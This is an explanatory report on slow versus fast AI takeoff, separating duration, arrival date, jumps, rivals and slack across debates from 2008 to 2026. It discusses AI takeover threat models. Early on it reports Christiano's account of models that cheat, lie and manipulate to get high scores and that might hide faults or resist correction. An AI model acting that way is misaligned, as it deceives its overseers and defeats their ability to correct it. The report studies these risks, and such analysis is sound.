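# Slow and fast AI takeoff: separating duration, arrival date, jumps, rivals and slack

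## What do people mean when they call an AI takeoff slow or fast?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching people at demanding intellectual work to far exceeding them. Writers disagree about what marks its start and end. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the debate, ends the period with a system that is superintelligent and "capable enough to control the fate of civilization". In this report, "takeoff" means the transition from AI that can do most of the work of AI research to AI far beyond human ability, unless a writer defines it differently.

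The starting point is AI research because of a feedback loop in which each improvement in AI shortens the wait for the next. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, illustrates the loop with a programming assistant that does perhaps 1 percent of the work of building a new AI. Later systems might do 5 percent, then 50 percent. A system with all the abilities of a human researcher could do all of it, running as millions of copies that work faster than people.

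Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its developers intend. It is hard because developers train a modern AI model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and find out afterwards what they have made. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When trainers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Paul Christiano, who gives the lectures, co-invented one of the main training methods and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. Developers can usually correct a weak system that cheats, but a system that outthinks them might hide the fault or resist correction. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems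 take control from humans, at something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

The speed of a takeoff matters because corrections take time. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, warns in its textbook that in a fast takeoff, safety measures might have to work the first time because nobody would have time to fix them. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment. But people who agree that speed matters have often meant different quantities by it, and the history of the definitions explains why.

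### The main definitions since 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether AI would go "foom", a word that imitates the sound of a sudden expansion. They debated the question again on stage in June 2011, and Hanson returned to it in 2014, according to the overview *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

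Yudkowsky's case for a hard takeoff rests on AI taking over from humans the work of improving it. *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008, compares this change to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains a constant amount each year, so the total follows y = mt, where t is time and m the rate. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest gains in proportion to what she already has, dy/dt = my, so her wealth grows exponentially, as e^(mt). Humans improving an AI at a steady pace are like the first investor, and an AI improving itself is like the second. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to peter out, because each improvement yields too little further improvement, or to accelerate rapidly. Growth slow enough for humans to follow would require returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely.

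A reader objected under the post that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast from slow. The objection is mathematically correct, since ability doubles every 0.7/m units of time, which could be a day or a decade. Yudkowsky did not estimate m. He thought real progress would contain too many lumps and lucky finds for anyone to calculate the curve, and he kept to the qualitative forecast.

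Hanson objected more to the idea that takeoff would happen within one project than to its speed. He doubted that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go, within weeks, from weaker than one person to stronger than everyone together. In his view, intelligence is a large collection of separate skills. Many firms improve these skills and sell the results to each other, so no project can pull far ahead through a single improvement. But he thought that an economy of emulated human brains might double its output in months, so his takeoff is fast in calendar time and "slow" only compared with Yudkowsky's.

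The philosopher Nick Bostrom chose clock time. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he counted from human-level machine intelligence to "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff covers that distance in minutes to days, a moderate one in months or years, and a slow one in decades or centuries. (Weeks belong to no class.) *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives the formula behind his forecast:

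Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given effort. Bostrom expected the effort to rise when human-level AI attracts money and talent, and to rise faster after a "crossover", after which the system does most of the improving itself. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall. He therefore concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. One member of the reading group thought this conclusion was hasty, because projects often gain effort without growing to rival the rest of the world, and the chapter gave no sense of how much effort the crossover would take.

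Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defined takeoff speed by the growth of world output. A takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which means it grows a little under 3 percent a year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100 percent; neither has happened yet. Christiano expected the slower doubling to come first because developers can usually build a slightly worse version of something before the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world a great deal.

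Daniel Kokotajlo, working for the research group AI Impacts, checked whether past growth had ever failed this test. He found two apparent cases in estimates of past output. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, probably without the earlier doubling that the test requires, though the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution passes the test, so it counts as slow. A "slow" takeoff can therefore be an upheaval, and predicting one does not mean predicting a safe one. Christiano now expects much faster gains in AI ability within a year or two, and thinks that developers should probably slow down already.

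By 2020 so many definitions were in use that the researcher Matthew Barnett compiled a list of them on LessWrong. People would argue for a slow or a fast takeoff, he complained, and when he asked them to specify the term they turned out to mean something other than what he had assumed. Besides the definitions above, his taxonomy contains these:

- Continuous takeoff, which he had defined himself: AI ability develops in line with what an extrapolation of past progress would lead one to expect.
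- Eric Drexler's picture of many specialised AI services that improve one another, with no single system in the lead.
- Tobias Baumann's proposal to track how quickly autonomous AI systems account for a rising share of world economic activity, with time counted by the clock, by economic growth or by the pace of social change.
- "No takeoff", the view that economic growth will never accelerate to a very high level. Christiano's test needs this entry, because it presupposes that a one-year doubling comes at some point.

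Barnett's list shows that people arguing about takeoff were answering different questions: how widely progress spreads across projects, how long it takes, and how far it departs from the trend. The list omits two other questions that matter for safety, which are when the takeoff begins and how long the leading developer can wait.

### The five variables

People still use one word to cover several questions about takeoff. LessWrong, for example, defines a hard takeoff as fast, abrupt and local, so a fast and abrupt project with four equal rivals fits the definition badly. This report treats duration, arrival date, jumps, rivals and slack as five separate variables.

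*Arrival date* is the calendar date at which the takeoff begins. People who expect an early arrival date have "short timelines". As the blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* points out, they still need to name the event they are dating, since one forecaster may mean AI that fully automates AI research and another may mean AI that can do every digital task.

*Duration* is the calendar time between a takeoff's start point and its end point. You can't work out how long a takeoff will last just from knowing when it will happen.

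*Continuity* means that AI ability follows its earlier trend, however steep, without a sudden *jump* above it. A jump is a gain in one step that would have taken a long time on the past trend. If an employee whose pay has risen by 3 percent a year gets a promotion worth 80 percent, she has jumped ahead by about twenty years of ordinary rises. A colleague whose pay rises by 30 percent every year has had no jump, yet within three years his pay has grown by more than 80 percent. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski down safely.

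*Contenders* are the developers close enough to the front to overtake the leader. A takeoff is "unipolar" if it has one contender and "multipolar" if it has several.

The *lead* is how far the leader is ahead of the next contender, in months for AI developers and in minutes for cyclists. *Slack* is the part of the lead that the leader can and will use for safety before anyone overtakes. Suppose a rider who is two minutes ahead has a loose brake. She may have ninety seconds of slack to fix it, because she needs the other thirty to get back up to speed. If her team manager forbids her to stop, or she doesn't believe the brake is loose, she still has her lead but no slack.

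An *overhang* is a stock of unused compute (the chips and electricity that AI runs on) or of known methods that a developer could exploit quickly. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compared a processor that runs at two billion cycles a second with a neuron that fires about a hundred times a second. He argued that if researchers lack only the theory, getting it right could produce a huge jolt. Members of the *Superintelligence* reading group doubted that such stocks would last, because developers struggling towards human-level AI have good reason to use cheap resources on the way. For example, an AI that learned to read would already have read most of the internet by the time it matched a human. An overhang can shorten the duration of a takeoff or produce a jump, but its size can also change without changing the other quantities.

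### One sentence, five claims

*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* notes that people generally consider a slow takeoff safer, and judges that it is more likely to end well overall, but not unambiguously safer. Someone who says "a slow takeoff would be safer" may be making any of five claims.

If "slow" means late, a slow takeoff would be safer because researchers would have more years to prepare. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, call today's safety work near-sighted because nobody knows what form the eventual AI will take, so specific work done now may not help.

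If the speaker means duration, the claim is that a *long* takeoff would be safer. Researchers would have more time to work with systems that resemble the dangerous ones, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would also have time to grow, and the total amount of safety work would grow with it, perhaps to hundreds of times what had been done before. Both figures are order-of-magnitude guesses. Amodei's extra year or two could support either this claim or the one about arrival date, because a later takeoff and a longer one would both delay the critical level.

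The argument from continuity is that a *smooth* takeoff would be safer because it would bring fewer surprises. Each system would differ little from the one before it, so developers could learn something about the new system from tests on the old one, and failures might show up while they were still small. This argument doesn't require the takeoff to be long.

A speaker who is thinking about contenders means that a takeoff with several developers near the front would be safer. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff is more likely to end this way, because rivals have time to catch up and commercial developers license out copies. With several systems, the balance of power would stay closer to today's, and the outcome would depend less on any single system behaving well. They are unsure whether the effect is good overall. Others fear that rival AI systems would put all available resources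 into beating each other and leave little for people.

The claim about slack is that a takeoff would be safer if the leader could pause without losing too much to its rivals. Slack depends on rivalry and on willingness to pause, so takeoffs with and without it could involve the same technology. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a model of three competing AI developers. In the version where the takeoff would last 36 months at full speed, the racing developers put half of their compute into building stronger models. When they coordinate, that share drops to 0.15 percent and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 4 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption of the model, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is not an estimate of the risk.

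Advocates often make several of these claims together. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* combines three variables in its title (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a human). It argues separately that slow, continuous takeoff is safer than fast, discontinuous takeoff, that the slow, continuous kind is more likely if timelines are short, and that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it. A reader could accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest. The paper also notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, usually speaks only of "slow takeoff", and takes him to mean slow and continuous.

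### Where the clock starts and stops

Even when people clearly mean duration, their claim is vague unless they name a start point and an end point. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Yudkowsky's version of takeoff as taking anywhere from a few hours to a few years, "depending on what point you measured from". Recent models put both points inside the AI companies. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), for example, takeoff runs from an "Automated Coder", which automates the engineering work of machine learning, to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain.

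| Writer | The clock starts at | The clock stops at | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, as summarised in *Superintelligence 6* | Human-level machine intelligence | Strong superintelligence | Fast: minutes to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or centuries |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Near human-level AI | AI far beyond us in almost all areas, or AI doing almost all productive work | Fast: days, weeks or months. Slow: years or decades |
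| Davidson, as described in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* | AI able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value | AI able to do 100 percent | About three years |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Automated Coder | AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain | 18 months at full speed |

Bostrom would call both a six-month takeoff and an eighteen-month takeoff moderate. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the six-month takeoff fast. They would call the eighteen-month takeoff slow if it had to go in one of their two classes.

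Changing the starting point also changes the forecast. Davidson gave about a 25 percent chance that, if human-level AI arrives by 2100, AI will go from being able to do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to all of them in less than a year. He gave about a 10 percent chance for going from 20 to 100 percent of AI research tasks alone that quickly. He expected AI to automate AI research earlier than the wider economy, so the economic measure starts later, when AI is already speeding up its own development.

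Even with fixed start and end points, a takeoff's length is uncertain and depends partly on developers' choices. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports one published set of forecasts for the time from the Automated Coder to AI above the best human experts. The median estimates lie between 9 and 18 months. Each forecast also leaves a 10 percent chance of a much longer takeoff, lasting more than 3.6 years in the lowest forecast and more than 15.5 years in the highest. In the paper's main version, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and 69 months when the developers coordinate.

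Whether a takeoff counts as fast also depends on whether it is measured in the laboratory or in the economy. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguish the speed at which AI's capabilities improve from the speed at which its impact on the world grows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a case where capabilities improve quickly inside laboratories while use spreads slowly, and outsiders see little until the companies decide to deploy. Christiano's output test would show nothing unusual during that period.

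In 2024, a commenter on a LessWrong post suggested measuring takeoff from "wakeup" to "takeover capable AIs". The post had criticized "slow takeoff" as a terrible term because people hear it as "late". Wakeup is when AI first becomes capable enough for senior people in government to understand that human-level and superhuman systems are coming. Takeover-capable AIs are the first set of systems that could together take over the world if they wanted to. The commenter cared about this interval because governments might take unprecedented action during it, so anyone planning for such action needs to know how long it lasts.

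The commenter conceded that both points are vague and depend on more than AI. Who holds office affects when a government notices what is happening, and the strength of institutions affects what a takeover would require. Some people think AI will never be capable of one. But the proposal measures how long governments have to act, which measures of laboratory progress miss. Suppose a takeoff lasts eighteen months, AI becomes able to take over only at the very end, and senior officials notice what is happening after a year. Governments then have six months, although engineers have had eighteen. If officials notice two years before the takeoff begins, governments have three and a half years, even though nothing about the AI has changed.

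The same commenter found little use for binary labels such as "slow" and "fast", because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. They preferred to define a start point and an end point and then estimate the time between them in numbers. Another reader of the post suggested naming the expected unit of time, as in a days-long, months-long or years-long takeoff.

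## Is a slow takeoff a late one, and would starting sooner make it slower?

In a 2024 LessWrong post, Raemon called "slow takeoff" a terrible term, having long heard it as a forecast that powerful AI was further away. Christiano, who popularised the term, happened to expect both a later arrival and smoother progress, so the two ideas were easy to confuse. But a smooth takeoff can finish earlier than a sharp one, and Raemon weakly expected that it usually would. In a smooth takeoff, each generation of AI helps developers build the next, whereas in a sharp one developers work at roughly human speed until near the end, when they start seriously using AI for AI research.

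Raemon worried particularly that policymakers who heard experts predict a "slow takeoff" might decide it was a problem for the next decade, and offered to bet that this misreading would have real consequences. One reader was willing to bet against that if the test was whether the US president would use the phrase in a speech. Raemon wanted people to say "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. Another reader thought "smooth" was little better, because it suggests progress that ordinary people could follow and control, and even a smooth takeoff might look abrupt to them.

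### Sooner or later than what?

Christiano claimed in a 2018 essay that a slower takeoff means AI changes the world more, and sooner. He thought that people who expect a slow takeoff and people who expect a fast one mainly disagree about the AI that comes before superintelligence. He expected weaker systems to have already transformed the world by then. The opposing view is that these systems will be far less useful, and that the world will look much as it did in 2018 until someone is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose their will on everyone else.

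In an online chat in September 2021, Yudkowsky called this wording disingenuous. He said people who predict a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from the present. They expect them "earlier" only relative to the date when superintelligence comes within reach, and that date depends on what you believe about how AI ability grows. In the graph he considered correct, the slow line starts a little before the fast line peaks, climbs gradually and peaks later.

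If two forecasters disagree about how long takeoff will last, the one who expects a longer takeoff must expect an earlier start if they agree on the end date, or a later end if they agree on the start date. Christiano's "sooner" is true of two forecasts with the same end date, and Yudkowsky objected that nothing requires them to share one. He was right, but in his own graph he assumed that the slow takeoff hardly begins until the fast one is nearly over. Someone who thinks weak AI is already useful has no reason to accept that assumption.

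Useful weak AI may even make superintelligence arrive sooner. A reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* pointed out that coding assistants already speed up AI research. The reader argued that the world would have more time overall if developers kept every AI tool unused until they could build full superintelligence.

### Three paths

Suppose that the arrival of "useful AI" starts the takeoff and superintelligence ends it. Here are three invented paths:

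| Path | Useful AI | Superintelligence | Duration | Years from 2026 to useful AI | Years from 2026 to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and long | 2027 | 2031 | 4 years | 1 | 5 |
| Later and short | 2031 | 2032 | 1 year | 5 | 6 |
| Latest and long | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years | 9 | 13 |

The early, long takeoff lasts four times as long as the later, short one, but superintelligence arrives a year earlier. An official who relaxed after being told in 2026 to expect a "slow" takeoff would have a year less before superintelligence than a colleague told to expect a "fast" one. The official would still see useful AI four years sooner and have four years to react to it.

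The first and third paths last equally long but end eight years apart, so knowing that a takeoff is slow isn't enough to know when to be ready for it. To reproduce Yudkowsky's graph, you would need a fourth path that begins in late 2031, just before the short takeoff ends, and runs to about 2035.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't particularly worried about AI wiping out humanity make a forecast like the first path, in which AGI comes very soon but takes a very long time to transform the world. To pin down the disagreement about takeoff speed, Cotra asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can automate all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would then make in each calendar year. One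 person might say two and another a hundred, although both agree that the AI arrives in 2028.

### When the date is evidence about the duration

A takeoff's duration and its arrival date are separate variables, but learning one can change a reasonable estimate of the other. Kokotajlo made this argument while commenting on the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky. He reasoned that if human-level AI came in 2030 after a takeoff that was slow by Christiano's output test, world output should double in 2029, should already have doubled between 2025 and 2028, and should probably have been accelerating as he wrote, but he saw no sign that it was.

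A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense was hard to reconcile with human-level AI within ten years, so a forecaster had to give up some confidence in one of them. Kokotajlo mostly gave up on the slow takeoff. By his account, Christiano mostly gave up on the early arrival, and had said in conversation that if AGI came within ten years, the takeoff would probably be fast. Christiano similarly told Yudkowsky in 2021 that his prediction would have been wrong if AI was building structures around the sun by 2025, though 2025 might well "feel crazy" without refuting it.

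On Kokotajlo's argument, early arrival is evidence for a *fast* takeoff, at least as Christiano measured it, by world output. The argument depends on output being the right measure. Kokotajlo doubted that it was, because he thought humanity would probably pass the point of no return before world output accelerated. Someone who measures takeoff by AI ability can consistently expect it to start early and last a long time.

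### Altman's four combinations

In a plan for AGI that OpenAI published in 2023, Altman wrote that AGI could arrive soon or far in the future, and that the takeoff from the first AGI to more powerful successors could be slow or fast. Many people at the company, he wrote, thought the safest of the four combinations was an early arrival with a slow takeoff. Coordination seemed easier if AGI arrived early, and a slow takeoff seemed more likely because there would probably be less of a compute overhang. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

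*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is a LessWrong reconstruction of this argument by two people outside OpenAI, neither of whom fully accepted it. They wanted to state it well enough that Altman would recognise it as his own. They conceded that a late slow takeoff would be better than an early one if both were possible, because it would last just as long and researchers would have more time before it. Altman's combination of short timelines and a slow takeoff can therefore be the best one to aim for only if starting late makes a slow takeoff unlikely.

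If a year during takeoff is worth *k* times as much for safety as a year before it, the paths can be compared by counting years from 2026. The early and long path has one year before takeoff and four during it, so it is worth 1 + 4*k*. The later and short path is worth 5 + *k*, and the latest and long path is worth 9 + 4*k*. The early and long path beats the later and short one if *k* is more than 4/3, but the latest and long path beats both whatever *k* is. The case for starting early therefore depends on the latest and long path being unlikely enough.

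Now suppose that developers can choose a start in 2027 or 2031, and that either takeoff could last one year or four. Let *p* be the chance of the longer one after an early start and *q* the chance after a late start. The early start is then worth 1 + *k*(1 + 3*p*) on average, and the late start 5 + *k*(1 + 3*q*). Starting early wins if

*k*(*p* − *q*) > 4/3

If a year during takeoff is worth three times as much as a year before, the early start must raise the chance of a long takeoff by more than 44 percentage points. If it is worth ten times as much, the early start must raise that chance by more than 13 points. The calculation wrongly treats all years before takeoff as equally useful, and likewise all years during it, but it separates what someone making the argument has to show about *k* from what they have to show about *p* and *q*.

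### What is a year during takeoff worth?

The reconstruction gives three reasons for a high *k*. Safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems. Governments, which often respond to events instead of anticipating them, could draft rules for AI that already exists. And people could learn to live with AI systems and defend themselves against them. One commenter on Altman's plan thought most of the safety community's present work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, although the gap for an average year might be smaller. The commenter calculated that if later years are worth twice as much as present ones, losing a year now and getting half a year back later breaks even.

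The years before a takeoff also affect how well people can use the years during it. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If that growth continued, the community's resources would be two to six times larger after eight more years. Researchers who start work in 2028 could be training others in 2035, but only if the takeoff hasn't already happened.

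So *k* is probably above one, perhaps well above, and few people in this debate dispute that. There is much more disagreement about whether an early start makes the takeoff longer.

### Is it easier to coordinate now?

Coordination can lengthen a takeoff because developers who agree to go slowly can do so without losing to each other. When the reconstruction appeared, it described only a handful of leading developers, all Western, most of which took AI risk seriously. Training also needed so much compute that everybody could see who was doing it. Over time there might be more developers, some of them Chinese, and training might need little enough compute to hide.

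Events in 2026 support part of this. Inc. Russia reported in July that 1,178 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to back international work on ways to slow frontier AI if necessary, and that OpenAI and Anthropic supported them. Thirty companies in ten countries would be unlikely to agree on that much so quickly. But the group of contenders already looked less Western than it had in 2023. After the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI's head of strategic foresight warned that such models could undermine the leading labs' business.

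Support for an agreement also does not mean that one exists. In late November, OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). An early takeoff gives governments less time to prepare. Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, there will be no binding international agreement on the most powerful AI and no large US government investment in safety. Starting early may make it easier for companies to reach an agreement but harder for states to do so.

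### Does an early start leave less overhang?

Altman's phrase "less of a compute overhang" puzzled another reader of his plan. The reader pointed out that developers could still greatly increase their use of compute over the next few years. If AGI came very soon, before they had done so, whoever built it could add compute quickly and get fast gains. On that reasoning, early arrival leaves more overhang.

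Someone replied that Altman probably had a different comparison in mind. If the world put off work on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI could perhaps run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader accepted this as an argument but noted that it assumed people would stop work. A ten-year timeline could mean ten years of continued research that ends in AGI, or ten years without research followed by AGI almost at once. Only the second leaves a decade of chip improvements unused.

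They were also talking about different kinds of overhang. A developer can have an overhang of money it hasn't spent on training, better chips it hasn't used, or more efficient software that nobody has found yet. Altman's critic was thinking mainly of money, and the reply was about chips. Software may matter most, according to *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, which tries to combine all three in one calculation.

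The model adds up capability on a logarithmic scale:

log(capability) = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Investment is in dollars, hardware efficiency is computation per dollar, and software efficiency is capability per unit of computation. Multiplying the three gives capability, and takeoff starts when capability reaches a fixed level, which the author sets at 10³⁶ units. A developer who spends ten times more can reach that level with chips or software that are ten times less efficient. AI researchers can make the missing efficiency gains quickly after takeoff starts. Spending more therefore uses up the money overhang and leaves a larger hardware or software overhang.

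Higher spending also lets a developer run more copies of a newly trained model as researchers, using the same computers that trained it. The author assumes that a hundred times more money buys ten times more copies. Ten times more copies produce only about three times more research, because clones tend to duplicate each other's work. Research output therefore grows with the fourth root of investment. To get the speed at the start of takeoff, the amount remaining in each of the three stocks is multiplied by how quickly developers can use it up, and the results are added together. The software part is also multiplied by the fourth root of investment.

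The author then made developers use up the overhang of money three times faster before takeoff. Without the effect of the extra copies, the top speed of takeoff rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. With that effect, it rose from 24 to 52. The author invented or roughly guessed many of the inputs and warns that only the relative change means anything. The speeds themselves are absurdly high, and the stocks would run out before anyone could sustain them for a year. They also measure only the steepest stretch of the takeoff, so they don't show how much the length of the whole takeoff changes.

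The author checked the direction of the effect against Tom Davidson's more detailed takeoff model, where faster growth in spending also produced a faster takeoff. The author didn't think this was enough to show that the simpler model was correct, and added that the simpler model might greatly overstate the effect of the copies.

The model treats the overhang of money as fixed, but a reader pointed out under the post that it doubles every couple of years, because the world produces more and more AI chips and a single training run could use a growing number of them. Spending quickly gives the overhang less time to grow. The author found the point interesting and said they would see whether they could correct the model. Until somebody does, the model gives a reason to doubt that faster spending makes takeoff slower, but it can't establish that faster spending makes takeoff faster.

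The model's result also differs when arrival is far away. If developers will be spending as much as they can by the time takeoff begins, whatever they do today, then extra spending now does not change the speed of takeoff, and it gives researchers longer to study capable models.

### Six months now for three later

A pause raises the same problem in reverse. One reader of the reconstruction estimated the size of the effect by guessing that better algorithms contribute about as much to progress as better chips. On that guess, if developers stop improving AI for six months while chips keep improving, they come back to about three months' worth of progress that they can make quickly. The pause would then give the world six more months at the present level of AI but three fewer at a higher level.

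On these figures, a pause is worthwhile if the lost months are worth less than twice as much as the gained ones. For someone who values late months ten times as highly, as the commenter on Altman's plan did for some work, the pause gains six units of value and loses thirty. The reader added that pausing research on AI ability would also forgo some safety research, so the world would know less when it reached dangerous capabilities.

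But the lost months come right after the pause, while developers are using up the backlog. If takeoff is five years away, they lose three months with a model slightly better than today's, which are worth about as much as the months they gained. Only a pause shortly before or during takeoff loses the more valuable months. Similarly, using an overhang now lengthens the takeoff only if developers would otherwise have kept it until takeoff began.

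That may be why someone can value late months very highly and still oppose acceleration. The commenter who made the tenfold estimate thought the world would probably be safer if GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020, had been built ten years earlier. In that case, developers might have reached the level of early 2023 by 2018, and further scaling would have been slower because they had already taken the easy gains. But the commenter also thought faster progress had probably stopped being good on balance around the time of GPT-3.

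### Early, middle and late arrival

Altman expected an early arrival to bring the slower takeoff. Forethought expects the reverse. Its note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

| Fully automated AI research by the end of | Who leads | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Very probably one of the current leading US companies | Fast, with gains coming mostly from software |
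| 2035 | Probably a US developer, with a substantial chance of China | Probably slower than after a 2027 start |
| 2045 | The US or China, about equally likely | Probably the slowest, perhaps with a long period of using human-level AI workers |

Two arguments support the last column. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips and helping to build more of them. Software changes fastest and factories slowest, and AI will probably automate the faster processes first, so a later takeoff is more likely to depend on the slow work of making chips. The second argument is that if each improvement in AI is hard, expensive or time-consuming, AI takes longer both to reach the starting point and to go from there to superintelligence.

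The second argument doesn't imply that delaying AI would slow its takeoff, because in that argument a hard problem causes both the late arrival and the slow takeoff. A steep mountain makes a climber late to the halfway hut and slow from there to the summit, but setting off three hours late doesn't make the second half any steeper. The same caution applies to evidence on Altman's side. The illustrative model's author thinks that worlds where AGI comes early may well have softer takeoffs, but that *making* it come early by investing more would probably produce a harder one.

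What happens to duration therefore depends on why the arrival is late:

| Why the takeoff starts late | Likely effect on its duration |
|---|---|
| Each improvement turns out to be difficult | Longer, as Forethought argues |
| Developers stop research while chips keep improving | Shorter, because they return to a large overhang |
| Developers spend less on training while software research continues | Longer in the illustrative model, because less software progress remains and fewer copies can run |
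| Developers lack one key idea and find it late | Probably shorter, because they have plenty of compute to use it on |

Forethought expects a lower risk of AI takeover on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on the problem, society will know more, and the takeoff will be slower, though it doesn't conclude that the latest date is best. But an early superintelligence is more likely to be a descendant of today's models, which learn from human writing and so pick up a good deal about human values. A system trained some other way might be harder to align.

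It also estimates how good the future would be if humans avoided a takeover. The middle date comes out 30 to 50 percent better than 2027 and 55 to 90 percent better than 2045. An early, fast takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. A late one gives authoritarian governments more influence, and would also mean more years in which AI could help people make biological weapons but couldn't yet do much to prevent them.

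Each percentage is the product of four guessed probabilities. For each date, the two authors separately estimated the chances that the world avoids an extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values have power, and that they then reason well about what to do with it. For 2035, one of them multiplied 0.80, 0.96, 0.65 and 0.55 to get 0.27. The same author got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.14 for 2045, although the four figures given for 2045 multiply to 0.16. The authors call several of these numbers "illegible guesses". The ranking reflects their considered opinion about the trade-off between power concentration and Chinese influence, and it would change for someone who worried less about either.

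### Can anyone choose a slow takeoff?

A reader of the reconstruction objected that developers can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The reader then imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, the technology permits a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, and humanity's chance of survival is 1 percent if companies hold back and 0 percent if they accelerate. In the other, overhangs matter a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5 percent to 50 percent. Averaged over both worlds, the chance of survival is 25 percent if companies accelerate and 3 percent if they hold back.

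The reader acknowledged that these worlds are invented. The result comes almost entirely from the jump from 5 percent to 50, which rests on the disputed assumption that acceleration uses up overhangs and so makes takeoff much safer. If acceleration lowered the second figure instead, as it might if faster spending leaves more software progress to be made, holding back would be better in both worlds. The reader is still right that someone who controls only the start date should ask what effect it has in each kind of world.

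### What OpenAI has said since

In his public remarks in 2025 and 2026, Altman said more about when takeoff starts than about whether starting early makes it slower. In 2025 he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that takeoff had started, according to TechRadar. If he is right, nobody can still choose its start date. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He suggested that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, according to Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028*, though he allowed that this could be wrong.

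At the same summit, Altman defended releasing AI gradually so that society has time to adapt, and said this had worked "surprisingly well so far" (CIOL, *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028*, 2026). Gradual release makes the public's experience of AI smoother, but it doesn't necessarily lengthen the takeoff inside the company. In a July interview, he described progress as a continuing exponential curve without a single moment of ignition, according to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the conversation. Continuous progress could still be fast or slow, so his description leaves the duration of the takeoff open.

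On another podcast that summer, he accepted that AI progress might have to slow so that society could prepare, Inc. Russia reported. He said the difficulty was to slow down without letting the biggest developers shut out competitors or appear to collude. In 2023 he had criticised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, saying that it lacked technical detail about where to pause. By September 2026 he agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", a remark quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. That month he also argued that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

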